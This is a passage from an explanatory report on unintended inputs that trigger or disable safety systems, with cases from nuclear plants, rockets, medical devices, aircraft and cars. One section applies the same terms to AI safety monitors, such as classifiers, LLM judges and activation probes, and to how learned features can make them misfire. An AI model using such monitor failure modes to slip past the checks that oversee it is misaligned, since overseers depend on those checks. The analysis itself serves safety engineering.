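# Unintended inputs that trigger or disable safety systems, in engineering and in AI

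## What an unintended input channel is, and a case from a nuclear control room

A protective mechanism is a device, circuit, program or model designed to detect a danger and then warn, block or shut something down. Examples include smoke detectors, airbags and chatbot filters. A mechanism's intended input is the quantity its designers meant it to respond to, such as smoke or sudden deceleration. An unintended input channel is a route by which something else, often something ordinary like light, steam, dust or a magnet, changes what the mechanism does. This other input can trigger the mechanism when there is no danger or prevent it from responding when there is.

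### The Haddam Neck discharge

On 7 August 1997, a camera flash set off the fire-suppression system in the control room of Haddam Neck, a nuclear power plant in Connecticut. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the incident in *Inadvertent Control Room Halon Actuation due to a Camera Flash* (1997), a notice sent to every holder of a reactor operating licence. Operators had removed the fuel from the reactor and were preparing to decommission the plant, but spent fuel remained in the cooling pool and the control room still had a crew.

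That morning an electrician was running tests at the panel of the fire detection system, and a member of the training department was photographing the panel's indicators and controls to upgrade the training manual. The panel controlled the release of Halon, a gas that puts out fires. *This Picture's Worth a Thousand Words* (Lochbaum, 2012) explains that the system normally waits one minute between the warning alarm and the discharge so that people can get out.

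At 9:45 a.m. the photographer took a flash picture of the alarm reset and silence buttons inside the panel, and an annunciator in the panel sounded. Someone closed the cabinet door and checked the front, which showed no latched alarm. The door was open again when the photographer took a second flash picture, within two minutes of the first. This time the alarm sounded a different tone, which means discharge is imminent. Three to five seconds later Halon came out of the overhead nozzles.

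The discharge lasted 10 to 12 seconds. It made a loud roar and a fog, scattered papers, and knocked down ceiling tiles, pieces of their support frame and plastic light covers. One tile struck an operator as he was leaving but did not injure him. A piece of the frame broke the cover glass of a relay that gave backup protection to a 345-kilovolt power line. The staff had left the room within 30 seconds. The shift manager and a reactor operator went straight back in to check for fire and for anyone still inside. They wore no breathing apparatus because they knew from their training that a short exposure to Halon is not immediately life-threatening. Staff watched the control boards through the windows of the adjoining rooms, and went in when an alarm required it, until the room had its full crew again at 10:34.

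There were no major injuries, and the spent fuel pool stayed at about 94°F (34°C). According to the NRC, the discharge did not affect plant safety because the reactor was empty. The NRC warned that a similar discharge at a working plant could damage equipment and force the operators to control the plant from remote shutdown panels.

### How the plant traced the cause

The plant's tests pointed to the camera's light as the cause, though the electrician's work at the same panel and electrical interference from the camera were obvious alternatives. The panel contained an EPROM (erasable programmable read-only memory), a chip that stores a program and has a window in its casing through which light can erase it. The testers tried the flash of the Canon digital camera and the more intense flashbulb strip of a Polaroid SX-70. The Polaroid triggered the chip from about twice as far away. A more intense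 flash should work from farther away if the effect depends on how much light lands on the chip. If the light also spreads out as it does from a small lamp, double the distance implies that the Polaroid gave off roughly four times the light.

They also tried blocking the flash. Covering it with a black bag worked, as did covering the chip's window with tin foil or standard electrical tape. The bag and the tape are more informative than the foil, which can shield a circuit from radio energy as well as light. Plastic tape blocks light but lets radio waves through, so a camera that disturbed the panel by radio should have kept disturbing it. The plant concluded that the cause was light on a "poorly protected" EPROM and no other kind of electromagnetic interference.

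The manufacturer told the plant that strong light could disturb the chip unpredictably, depending on the light's intensity and its angle through the chip's window. That would explain why one flash only sounded an alarm while the next, from the same camera, made the system skip its one-minute delay. Nobody seems to have established exactly how the light produced these effects inside the chip.

Lochbaum, who wrote on nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thought that even if someone had asked every worker at the site beforehand about the danger of a flash photograph, probably none of them would have named this outcome. That is plausible, but the people who made and installed chips of this kind had a reason to cover them. EPROM manufacturers recommend an opaque cover over the window once the chip holds its program, because even normal room light contains the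 wavelength that erases it. On this panel, the cover was missing or inadequate.

Much other plant equipment used the same kind of chip. The NRC named Halon and carbon dioxide systems in cable-spreading rooms, relay rooms and emergency diesel generator rooms. It also listed the generators' controls, battery chargers and inverters, smoke detectors, security sensors, the Foxboro Spec 200 family of process controllers, and the controls of Terry turbines (steam turbines that drive pumps). In any of these, light through a chip's uncovered window could in principle erase the program or trigger an unintended action. A shared weakness like this can also lead to a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason.

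### Source, path, sensitive element, action

The chain of events at Haddam Neck had four links, and any unintended input channel can be described in the same way. The source was the flash. The path was through the open cabinet door and the bare window on the chip. The sensitive element, the part that responds to the unintended input, was the EPROM. The mechanism's action was to skip the delay and release the gas.

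The description is useful because breaking any one link is enough to prevent the unintended trigger. After the event, the plant put up signs forbidding photography inside fire-system cabinets. The signs address the source, but they depend on people reading them and don't protect against a bright work lamp. Tape over the window blocks the path for light from any source and costs almost nothing. A chip without a window would remove the sensitive element. A separate timer could limit the action by holding back the gas for a minute whatever the chip does.

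An accident in Idaho a year later had the same four links, but in a much less visible place. On 28 July 1998, thirteen workers were switching off circuit breakers before maintenance in a building at a federal research site. As they opened the last 4,160-volt breaker, the building's carbon dioxide fire-suppression system discharged, although there was no fire, and no evacuation alarm sounded. One worker died and three others went to hospital. The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Identification of the Specific Mechanism by which the CO2 System* (1999) traced the discharge to the design of the fire panel.

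The source in this case was the loss of mains power. The path was the panel's power supply, which let the voltage at the microprocessor drop below its working range (5 volts, plus or minus 10%) before the standby battery took over. The microprocessor, the sensitive element, then put out stray pulses, some of which happened to match the signals that release the gas. The chips downstream responded to these pulses as they would to real signals, and the release circuits fired because they still had enough voltage.

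The problem rarely appeared when the panel used its built-in charger and batteries in good condition, because current flowed back from the battery and held the voltage up. The building had larger batteries, for which the panel's maker required an external charger. The installers fitted one according to the instructions, which stopped this back-flow and left the panel open to the problem.

### Acting without cause and failing to act

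Spurious activation means that a protective mechanism acts when there is no danger. Failure to act means that the danger is present but the mechanism does not respond, or that something has switched it off. Reliability engineers make the same distinction using the term "demand", the condition that calls for the safety function. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* divides the failures of safety systems into those that perform without a demand and those that do not perform on demand. Their earlier paper, *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (2008), distinguishes a spurious operation, in which a single component acts, from a spurious trip, in which a whole safety function acts, and a spurious shutdown, in which the process stops. In the Haddam Neck and Idaho cases, the whole safety function acted.

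A safety system that activates without need can be dangerous, though this is usually seen as less serious than a failure to act. IEC 61508, the main international standard on the safety of electronic control systems, classes a failure that spuriously puts equipment into a safe state as a "safe failure". That term is often reasonable for a valve that closes a pipeline without need, but it does not fit what happened in Idaho, where the protective action filled a room with gas that people could not breathe. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that inflates while the car is moving normally. They also point out that a false shutdown stresses equipment and that the restart that follows carries its own risks.

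Spurious activation can also cause a safety system to fail to act later. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) warns that if a safety function trips too often, operators stop trusting it and may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. The effect was more direct at Haddam Neck, where the false discharge used up the Halon and the plant needed substitute fire protection until it could restore the system.

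In other cases the protective action disables a different safeguard. The Dresden 2 reactor in Illinois was at full power in December 1981 when humidity and dust set off a smoke detector in the room that housed the high-pressure coolant injection system, part of the reactor's emergency cooling. The detector started the water deluge. Staff later found water in an oil sample from the injection system and declared that system inoperable. By coincidence, they also found that a broken wire had disabled the automatic depressurisation system, another part of the emergency cooling.

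The Dresden case comes from *Evaluation of Generic Issue 57*, a 1992 study for the NRC by Lambright, Lynch and colleagues. The study compiled activations of fire-suppression systems at US nuclear plants between 1980 and 1989. It counted 121 inadvertent activations after the reactors had first started up and 17 intended ones, a ratio of about seven to one. The 121 include activations caused by human error and loose fittings as well as by steam, dust and humidity. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the recorded activations caused by unintended inputs, and gives little indication of their actual share.

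### Why more sensors do not solve it

Designing a system to reduce one kind of failure tends to increase the other. Take a pipeline with two shutdown valves in a row, where closing either valve stops the flow. In an emergency, the flow continues only if both valves fail to close. But the flow also stops if either valve closes for no reason, so false shutdowns happen twice as often as with a single valve. In general, a system that acts when at least *k* of its *n* components signal for action can tolerate *n* − *k* components that fail to respond and *k* − 1 that respond falsely.

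Designers often settle on two out of three as a compromise. Let λ be the rate at which one sensor acts spuriously, β the fraction of those events that hit all the sensors together for a shared reason, and *T* the average time to repair a sensor. Both Lundteigen and Rausand and Ye give the resulting rate of spurious trips as approximately

6[(1 − β)λ]²*T* + βλ.

The squared term covers two sensors that go wrong independently, the second before anyone has repaired the first. The final term, βλ, covers shared causes. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor acts falsely once in ten years, that a repair takes a day, and that a tenth of the false actions have a shared cause. Independent coincidences then trip the system about once in 7,500 years and shared causes about once in 100 years, so shared causes account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

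This is a problem for unintended inputs, because several sensors often receive the same one. Dust in a room reaches every detector in it, and a lamp shines on every uncovered chip within range. Lundteigen and Rausand put one group of these inputs, false demands, into a separate term that voting does not reduce. Their examples are a reflection of the sun that a detector registers as a fire, and a real flame from welding. Three identical flame detectors facing the same welder will probably all raise the same false alarm. Adding sensors of a different type would help more than adding another of the same type.

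### What the term leaves out

One can tell an unintended input channel from a broken part by imagining the part replaced with a new one of the same model. If the trouble goes away, the part was broken, but if it comes back under the same conditions, there is a channel. No part had failed at Haddam Neck by this standard, although this is an inference and not the NRC's wording. Light affects chips of this type generally, and the plant found that the chip was poorly protected. The investigators in Idaho came close to actually making the replacement when they tested the building's panel and others of the same model and found the same defect.

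Unlike random noise, a channel has an identifiable source, and the effect becomes more likely when that source is present, though it need not occur every time. The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory reported over 1,000 tests in which staff cut the power to a panel that had either an external charger or disconnected batteries. One or more of the release heads fired on more than 30 occasions, around 3% of the time, and more often when the panel was warm. At that rate, ten tests in a row would pass without a release head firing about three times in four, so ten such tests would give little reason to think the panel was safe.

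A deliberate attack may use the same physical route as an accident, but an attacker seeks out the source and applies it intentionally. The photographer at Haddam Neck only wanted pictures for a manual. For accidents, the useful question is how often the source turns up near the mechanism in ordinary life. This report does not cover deliberate evasion, which raises separate problems.

### Three kinds of channel

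**Energy or matter that bypasses the sensor.** The flash at Haddam Neck acted on the electronics behind the fire detectors, as the voltage drop did in Idaho, so it didn't have to resemble smoke or heat. Improving the sensor doesn't help with channels like these, because they bypass it.

Some safety mechanisms measure only a stand-in for the danger, and other things can produce the same reading. In August 1987, a steam leak at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey opened a sprinkler head, which has a metal link that melts when it gets hot. The link worked as designed, but the heat came from steam rather than a fire. Lambright and colleagues recorded similar sprinkler activations there on two earlier dates that summer. The dust at Dresden is another example.

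**An inhibit input reached by accident.** Many protective mechanisms have a control that silences or suspends them for testing or maintenance. For example, doctors can suspend the shocks of an implanted defibrillator with a magnet, and the magnets in some phones can do the same if the phone is close enough. The defibrillator then won't deliver a shock, and there may be no outward sign of this until the patient needs one. The buttons in the Haddam Neck photograph were inhibit inputs of a sort, and pressing the silence button with an elbow would have been an accident of this kind.

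### The same terms for AI monitors

An AI safety monitor is a program, often itself a model, that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states for danger. Some monitors are text classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort text into harmful and harmless. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to decide whether a given text is harmful. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Monitors commonly produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a set threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, which corresponds to spurious activation. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous cases that it misses, which corresponds to failure to act. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones,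 much as the second valve on the pipeline does. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% that checks a million harmless messages a day will flag 10,000 of them. The sensitive element in such a monitor would be a learned feature, for instance a word that was common in the harmful training examples but also appears in a harmless question.

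## Light, radio waves and radiation acting on circuits

The flash at Haddam Neck and the voltage drop in Idaho each caused a circuit to receive electricity that its designers had not planned for and respond as if it were a signal. Light, radio waves and fast particles from space can all produce such stray electricity. They get in by different routes, so a cover that stops one may not stop the others.

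### How light disturbs a chip

Most chips are thin slices of silicon, which conducts only when some of its electrons are free to move. Freeing an electron takes at least about 1.12 electronvolts (eV) of energy, an amount called the band gap. Light comes in packets of energy called photons, and a photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres. Light with a wavelength below about 1,100 nanometres can therefore free electrons in silicon. That range includes all visible light (roughly 400 to 700 nanometres) and the near infrared just beyond red.

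Each absorbed photon frees an electron and leaves a gap, or hole, which also behaves like a mobile charge. Transistors and diodes contain junctions between differently treated regions of silicon, with an electric field across each junction. If an electron and a hole appear near a junction, the field pulls them apart, producing a small current. Solar cells produce electricity this way. In a logic chip, the same current can push a voltage past the level at which a transistor switches. The current stops almost as soon as the light does and doesn't damage the chip, but the chip may already have released the gas.

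Ultraviolet light erases a memory chip by a slower process. An EPROM stores each bit as electric charge on a piece of silicon inside an insulating layer. An electron needs more than 3 eV to get over the insulator and escape, and only violet or ultraviolet photons supply that much energy. Few electrons escape at any moment, so an erasing lamp takes minutes. A camera flash lasts about a thousandth of a second, so a brief upset is a much more likely explanation for Haddam Neck than erasure. An erased chip also keeps failing until someone reprograms it, while a chip passes every test after a brief upset.

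### The Raspberry Pi 2

The Raspberry Pi 2 is a small computer sold as a bare circuit board for teaching and hobby projects. In February 2015, a user named Peter Onion noticed that his board powered down whenever he photographed it with a flash. The board isn't a safety device, but the case is unusually well documented because many owners could repeat the experiment at home.

A xenon camera flash or a laser pointer could make a Raspberry Pi computer restart. *Xenon Death Flash*, the maker's account of the problem, traced it to U16, a chip that regulates the voltage for the processor core. The light made U16 let the core voltage drop. Unlike most chips, which are encased in black plastic, U16 was a bare piece of silicon with solder balls on its underside. This type of package suits mobile devices because it is the smallest possible. A closed phone shields the chip from light, but an uncovered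 board leaves it exposed. Sunlight, LED camera flashes and an 1,800-lumen LED lamp had no effect.

The reason is probably how far the light penetrates, since every photon from a white LED has more than enough energy to free an electron in silicon. A chip designer who commented on the post pointed out that U16 sits upside down, with its working parts facing the board. Light from above has to pass through the full thickness of the silicon, which another commenter gave as 0.32 millimetres. Silicon absorbs most visible light within a few thousandths of a millimetre, so the charge appears too far from the transistors to have much effect. Infrared goes deeper, and xenon tubes emit strongly in the near infrared, while white LEDs emit almost none.

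The infrared explanation fits some owners' results better than others. One owner reported that a 500-watt halogen work light reset his board at close range. This fits because halogen lamps give off most of their energy as infrared, though it contradicts the company's statement that only intense bursts such as xenon flashes and laser pointers cause the problem. The effect of laser pointers is harder to explain, since red light doesn't get far into silicon. One commenter suggested that light also enters around the chip's edges and reflects off the board underneath, which would explain Raspberry Pi's advice to cover the sides of the chip as well as the top.

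A xenon tube also gives off a strong electrical pulse, which one tester found caused false readings on poorly shielded probes. The laser pointer tests help rule out this pulse as the cause of the restarts, because a laser pointer produces no comparable pulse. According to a commenter who summarised the users' tests, shining a pointer on U16 alone could trigger the restart, and covering only U16 with an opaque mask prevented it.

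The company recommended an opaque case or covering the chip with a blob of Blu-Tack or Sugru (a mouldable rubber). A pellet of bread worked for one user. A cover for a chip like this has to block infrared, and nobody can check by eye whether it does. The company also said it was considering a different part for later boards, but that the lead times were months long.

The effect also depended on distance. One owner's camera had no effect beyond 50 centimetres, and another's restarted the board at one foot but not at three. An unexpected restart is a nuisance on a desk, but if the board were running a program to detect gas leaks, a leak would go undetected until the program was running again, and a later inspection would find no faulty part.

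### How radio gets in

Electromagnetic interference is the disturbance of a circuit by electrical or radio energy from another source. Radio energy can enter through any wire, because a wire in a radio field acts as an aerial, even if unintended. It picks up a signal particularly well when its length is about a quarter of the wavelength. At 150 megahertz, a frequency typical of two-way radios, the wavelength (the speed of light divided by the frequency) is 2 metres, so a quarter of it is 0.5 metres. Many sensor cables are at least that long. A metal screen around the cable keeps much of the signal out if the installer has connected the screen properly at its ends.

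It is less obvious why a slow circuit should notice. A temperature sensor's signal changes over seconds, while the radio signal reverses direction 300 million times a second and averages to zero. If every component responded in exact proportion to its input, the average would stay at zero. But transistors and diodes are non-linear, meaning that their output isn't quite proportional to their input. To a first approximation, an input *x* produces the output

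*v* = a₁*x* + a₂*x*²,

where a₁ is the ordinary gain and a₂ measures the departure from proportion. Suppose that the radio signal at the input is *x* = *A* cos ω*t*, where *A* is its strength and ω sets its frequency. Since cos² ω*t* equals ½(1 + cos 2ω*t*), the output is

*v* = a₁*A* cos ω*t* + a₂*A*²/2 + (a₂*A*²/2) cos 2ω*t*.

The first and last terms alternate rapidly and average to zero. The middle term, a₂*A*²/2, is a steady voltage. The component has turned part of the radio signal into a constant offset, a process called rectification, and the rest of the circuit responds to this offset as it would to a real reading.

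Suppose *A* is 0.1 volts and a₂ is 2 per volt. The offset is then 2 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.01 volts, or 10 millivolts. The most common type of thermocouple, a temperature sensor made from two different metals, produces only about 41 microvolts per degree Celsius. If the offset arises at the amplifier's input and a₁ is 1, the instrument's reading will be wrong by about 240 degrees. Depending on the sign of a₂, the reading will be either too high, which could shut down a furnace that is running normally, or too low, which could hide overheating.

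The offset is proportional to *A*², and well away from a transmitter the field's strength is inversely proportional to distance, so the offset falls with the square of distance. Moving a radio ten times farther away cuts the offset to a hundredth. A fault caused by a technician's radio may therefore disappear when the technician steps back from the cabinet to call for help. A filter that removes rapid signals has to come before the non-linear component, because the offset that component produces is as steady as the real reading and would pass through the filter.

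The offset varies with the strength of the radio signal. AM radio stations carry speech as variations in signal strength, so a non-linear component can recover the speech by accident. Leach and Alexander (1995), in *Electronic Systems Failures and Anomalies Attributed to Electromagnetic Interference*, a compilation of cases for NASA, describe this happening in a machine that recorded brain activity during surgery. Its plotting needles traced recognisable speech from a local AM station, strongly enough to hide the patient's signals. The interference entered through a shared electrical connection between the machine and the operating table, and bonding the two together removed it.

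### A false command on the launch pad

A non-linear component can also produce frequencies that no transmitter is sending. When signals of two frequencies arrive together, so that *x* = *A* cos ω₁*t* + *B* cos ω₂*t*, the squared term in the formula contributes

a₂*AB* cos(ω₁ + ω₂)*t* + a₂*AB* cos(ω₁ − ω₂)*t*.

These new signals appear at the sum and the difference of the original frequencies. Transmitters at 200 and 250 megahertz, for example, would produce signals at 450 and 50 megahertz. A receiver tuned to 450 megahertz would pick up the sum as if it were a transmission on its own channel.

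Leach and Alexander report a case of this kind at the Kennedy Space Center before an early test flight of the Saturn rocket. The rocket carried range safety receivers, which receive commands to shut down the engines, or to arm and fire the charges that destroy the rocket if it goes off course. During checks on the pad, these receivers picked up a signal that nobody had sent. The rocket also carried many transmitters for test data, and investigators worked out that some of their frequencies could combine with the frequency of a tracking transponder (a device that receives a radio signal and sends one back) to produce a signal very close to the safety receivers' frequency. The signals mixed outside the electronics, at the hinged covers of cable trays and the chain handrails on the launch tower. Metal parts that touch loosely can conduct unevenly, and this non-linearity lets them mix signals.

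That finding later explained a more serious event. A Saturn's safety receivers detected a command to cut off the engines while a crew was checking a Titan rocket on the neighbouring pad. The Titan's safety system used the same coded tones as the Saturn's but a different radio frequency, which should have prevented interference. But the Saturn's tracking transponder picked up the Titan's signal and retransmitted it. The retransmission mixed with the Saturn's own data signals and produced a valid command on the Saturn's channel.

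Neither system had a faulty part, and checking each rocket alone would not have revealed the problem. The engineers decided to fly with the transponder switched off and eventually removed it. Later they moved the data and safety transmissions to higher frequencies, where the combinations no longer fell on the safety channel.

### Other shutdowns without a cause

A drop in oil pressure can wreck an engine within minutes, so automatic systems often shut the engine down when the pressure falls. Leach and Alexander describe a US Navy ship that suddenly lost power while running at full power on a trial voyage. High-frequency radio transmissions had made an oil-pressure sensor read falsely low, and the automatic control shut down the power before the engineers could intervene. High frequency here means 3 to 30 megahertz, for which a quarter wavelength is between 2.5 and 25 metres, a plausible length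 for cables on a ship.

Interference can travel along power lines as well as through the air. Spacelab, a laboratory that flew in the Space Shuttle's payload bay, used data units that shut themselves off if their supply voltage stayed too low for a set time. On a 1985 mission, the crew switched on the vacuum cleaner from the Shuttle's middeck instead of the laboratory's own, and the voltage dropped and a data unit shut off. Nobody had tested that vacuum cleaner for interference before the flight. Like the fire panel in Idaho, the unit responded to a dip in its supply, but its designers had intended it to shut off at low voltage.

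The NRC has warned about trouble caused by portable radios in nuclear plants. Its *Information Notices Related to Fire Protection* include notice 83-83, *Use of Portable Radio Transmitters Inside Nuclear Power Plants*, from 1983. Notice 91-60, from 1991, dealt with radio interference in radiation alarms. The NRC issues these notices to share significant operating experience. They impose no requirements and don't measure how often such events happen.

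### Interference that silences a safeguard

An apnea monitor sounds an alarm when a sleeping person, often a baby, stops breathing. A doctor at a large university hospital reported that these monitors would not work in some of the surrounding neighbourhoods. After other reports of failures, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran tests and found that some commercial monitors could mistake low levels of interference for breathing, which would keep the alarm from sounding when breathing stopped. Leach and Alexander say this finding led to a recall. A sensor that stopped working would be safer, because the monitor would treat its flat signal as stopped breathing and sound the alarm.

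In another case, an ambulance crew had connected a 93-year-old heart attack patient to a combined heart monitor and defibrillator. The machine shut down every time the crew switched on the radio to ask for medical advice. The ambulance had a fibreglass roof in place of its original metal one, and a long-range aerial on top. Fibreglass lets through radio waves that a metal roof would have blocked. Each change probably seemed harmless to whoever made it. Leach and Alexander attribute the patient's death to the shutdowns, but they report no evidence on whether a patient of that age would have survived with a working machine.

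Early anti-lock brakes, which keep a vehicle's wheels from locking under hard braking, were also vulnerable to radio interference, and both cars and aircraft had accidents as a result. Mercedes-Benz cars had severe braking problems on one curved stretch of German motorway near a radio transmitter. A mesh screen along the road weakened the signal enough for the brakes to work properly there, but this short-term remedy did not protect the cars near other transmitters.

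Later remedies changed how the brakes responded to interference. Aircraft were given a switch that let the pilot turn off the anti-lock function and brake normally. Engineers designed car systems to revert to ordinary braking automatically, so the driver loses the protection against locked wheels but keeps the brakes, which is much better than losing both. Manufacturers eventually began testing the systems against interference before using them.

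### How reliable the interference cases are

Leach and Alexander warn that several of their cases, including the ship's loss of power, are unpublished anecdotes from NASA staff and contractors. They add that military records had details removed for security, and that companies were reluctant to discuss problems that might expose them to lawsuits. The compilation was meant to persuade NASA staff to keep taking interference seriously. It is useful for showing what can happen, but it gives no basis for estimating how often.

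The compilation's account of the 1967 fire on the aircraft carrier USS *Forrestal*, which killed 134 sailors, conflicts with the Navy's investigation. According to the compilation, the carrier's radar caused a landing jet to release munitions because a cable screen on the aircraft was badly connected. The munitions then struck an armed and fuelled fighter on deck. The Navy found that a rocket fired from a Phantom fighter parked on the deck, and attributed the firing to an electrical surge as the pilot switched from external to internal power. In both accounts an unwanted electrical signal fired a weapon, but they differ on where the aircraft was and where the signal came from. Radar interference is therefore not an established cause of the fire, though it is often cited as one.

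The evidence is strongest when someone switched the suspected source off and on again, because an effect that follows the switch several times in a row is unlikely to be a coincidence. One airline pilot asked a passenger to switch a laptop off and on at varying intervals, and reported that a navigation instrument clearly responded. An unwanted signal in a Saturn rocket's safety receivers also came and went as the searchlights around the launch pad were switched on and off.

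Comparing similar equipment can also help show whether radio waves caused a fault. In 1987 a US Army Black Hawk helicopter flew past a broadcasting tower in West Germany, and part of its tail moved without a command while false warnings appeared in the cockpit. The Navy's version, which was protected against the strong transmitters on ships, did not have similar problems. Leach and Alexander also link five Black Hawk crashes between 1981 and 1987 to nearby transmitters. Being close to a transmitter is much weaker evidence of interference, since helicopters crash for many reasons and often fly near towers.

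Incident databases are a poor guide to how often interference occurs. A search of 46,798 aviation safety reports, which were voluntary and mostly anonymous, found 56 that mentioned passengers' electronic devices. Interference seemed definite in 29 of these and possible in 12 more. The FDA received over 90 reports of interference with medical equipment between 1979 and 1993, and Leach and Alexander count six deaths among them. Many cases probably go unreported, because users may not suspect interference when a machine malfunctions, particularly if it works again once the radio is off. People may also blame interference for faults they can't otherwise explain, which would inflate the count.

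### Particles from space and the Airbus A320

A single fast particle can disturb a chip in much the same way as light, but in a far smaller spot. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, strike the atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, including neutrons. A neutron that hits a silicon atom inside a chip can produce charged fragments, which knock electrons loose along their paths. Freeing each electron takes about 3.6 eV on average, so a fragment that deposits a million electronvolts frees nearly 280,000 of them. That can be enough to change a memory cell from 0 to 1 or back, which engineers call a single event upset. The cell still works, and it holds the wrong value only until something rewrites it.

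Airbus suspected an upset of this kind after an incident on 30 October 2025. A JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The crew diverted to Tampa. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the preliminary text of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as given in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025). The news site Asianet Newsable described a plunge of thousands of feet, which the NTSB's figure contradicts.

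BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from France's air accident investigators, reports that the uncontrolled movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The movement probably happened during a switchover between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that raise or lower the nose and roll the aircraft. JetBlue's fault report listed the second ELAC as the cause.

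Airbus announced its suspicion on 28 November. Its alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, reported a vulnerability in one type of ELAC running software version L104 "in case of exposure to solar flares". Airbus warned that, in the worst case, a false elevator movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued emergency orders the same day. EASA told airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed a few flights without passengers to reach a workshop. Half the world's A320-family aircraft were affected, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. The FAA issued a formal rule, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), in January.

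The remedy was to go back to the previous software, L103+. Software can cure a problem with radiation, even though the same particles would strike the same chips, because airliners rely mainly on catching the errors that particles cause, as Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* Error-correcting memory can repair a wrong bit, but it doesn't cover upsets inside the processor. To handle those, several computers can make the same calculation and vote on the result, so that an upset in one doesn't affect the output.

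Software can add further protection. Daniels worked on the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, whose software kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the others. If new software omits such a check, an otherwise harmless upset can move the elevator. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that lacked enough protection of this kind and that the other computers did not cross-check. He wrote in May 2026 that Airbus had released no further information.

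Whether radiation caused the JetBlue incident remains uncertain. Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare*, an article in an aviation newsletter, reports that solar radiation was not unusually strong on 30 October. A solar storm did arrive between 11 and 13 November, while aircraft with L104 were still flying, but the article reports no known similar incidents from that period. SIDC's *Single event upset*, from a Belgian space-weather centre, cites an estimate of about 60 memory errors per hour per gigabyte at that storm's peak. For illustration, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have had an error about every 17 hours at that rate, and most errors would have hit data that didn't matter.

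These points count against a solar flare as the cause but do not rule out a particle strike. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, and one neutron could have been enough if it struck the wrong bit at the wrong moment. The lack of incidents during the November storm would then mean only that such a hit is very rare. It can't confirm the explanation, though, and a hit leaves no lasting damage for investigators to find.

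Investigators and regulators have been more cautious than Airbus was in its alert. The NTSB's preliminary text, which AeroInside dates to 29 January 2026, mentions a concern about the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. It also says that investigators sent components other than the ELACs to their makers for testing. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July, replaced the emergency order. It calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. It keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft but allows approved computers other than L103+.

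The A320's flight-envelope protections are software limits that help keep the aircraft from stalling or entering other dangerous states. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) says the company developed L104 to keep these protections available after more kinds of failure. For most models, L104 also added a limit on how far the nose can rise in "alternate law", a mode the aircraft falls back to after certain failures. By February 2026, the contents list of Airbus' *A320 family Digest of available enhancements* (2026) named only a different improvement under flight-envelope protection.

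The evidence so far doesn't show that a protection caused the JetBlue incident, although one that limits how far the nose can rise might lower the nose if it acted by mistake. Neither the NTSB's preliminary text nor EASA's directive says that a protection acted or that the aircraft was in alternate law, and EASA notes that the autopilot stayed engaged throughout.

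## Sound, vibration, gas, water and insects

Light, radio waves and particles disturb a circuit by creating stray electricity in it. Water can also disturb a device by connecting two terminals that should stay apart, noise by shaking the head of a disk drive off its track, and helium by seeping into the part that keeps a phone's time. In the cases below, the disturbance travelled through things that a circuit diagram leaves out, such as the drain hose above a circuit board, the air in the room or the frame that holds a drive.

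### From a spider's web to an airbag

In October 2013, Toyota recalled 802,769 Camry, Avalon and Venza cars in the United States because water from the air conditioner could reach the computer that controls the airbags. Toyota's *Defect Information Report* (2013), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes how this happened.

Water condenses inside a car's air conditioner and normally drains through a hose. In some cars a spider's web had blocked the hose, so the water collected at the bottom of the air conditioner's housing and leaked out through a seam directly above the airbag control module. If the module's circuit board got wet, neighbouring terminals could short-circuit.

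The leak usually turned on the airbag warning light, but it could disable the airbags or inflate them without a crash. The water could also damage a data line in the module and cut off power steering assistance.

The early reports, from July 2012 onwards, involved only warning lights, and Toyota decided to keep monitoring rather than recall the cars because the cases were few and strange. In May 2013 it began adding sealant to the seam on new cars. It then received two reports of side airbags inflating by themselves, one from the United States and one from Canada. A module recovered from one of the cars had stored a reading of sideways force although there had been no crash. Toyota ran tests to reproduce the fault and found that the module could misread its force sensor if two particular circuits shorted at the same instant. A single leak can cause both shorts, which would almost never coincide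 if they were unrelated.

By the time of the recall, Toyota knew of 35 cases of warning lights coming on and three of airbags inflating, according to a spokesperson quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Toyota Recalls 870,000 Units Due To Arachnophobia* (2013). (The headline figure may include cars sold outside the United States.) Three airbag cases among some 800,000 cars is about one in 270,000, so a test fleet of a few hundred cars would almost certainly have missed the problem.

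Dealers sealed the housing and fitted a cover above the module. This repair keeps water off the module without trying to keep spiders out, which is sensible because dirt in the hose could cause the same leak. Replacing only the wet module would have left the new one under the same seam. The dealer notices that Toyota (2014) sent to the regulator advised owners to watch for damp carpet in the footwell, which few drivers would connect with an airbag.

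### Resonance

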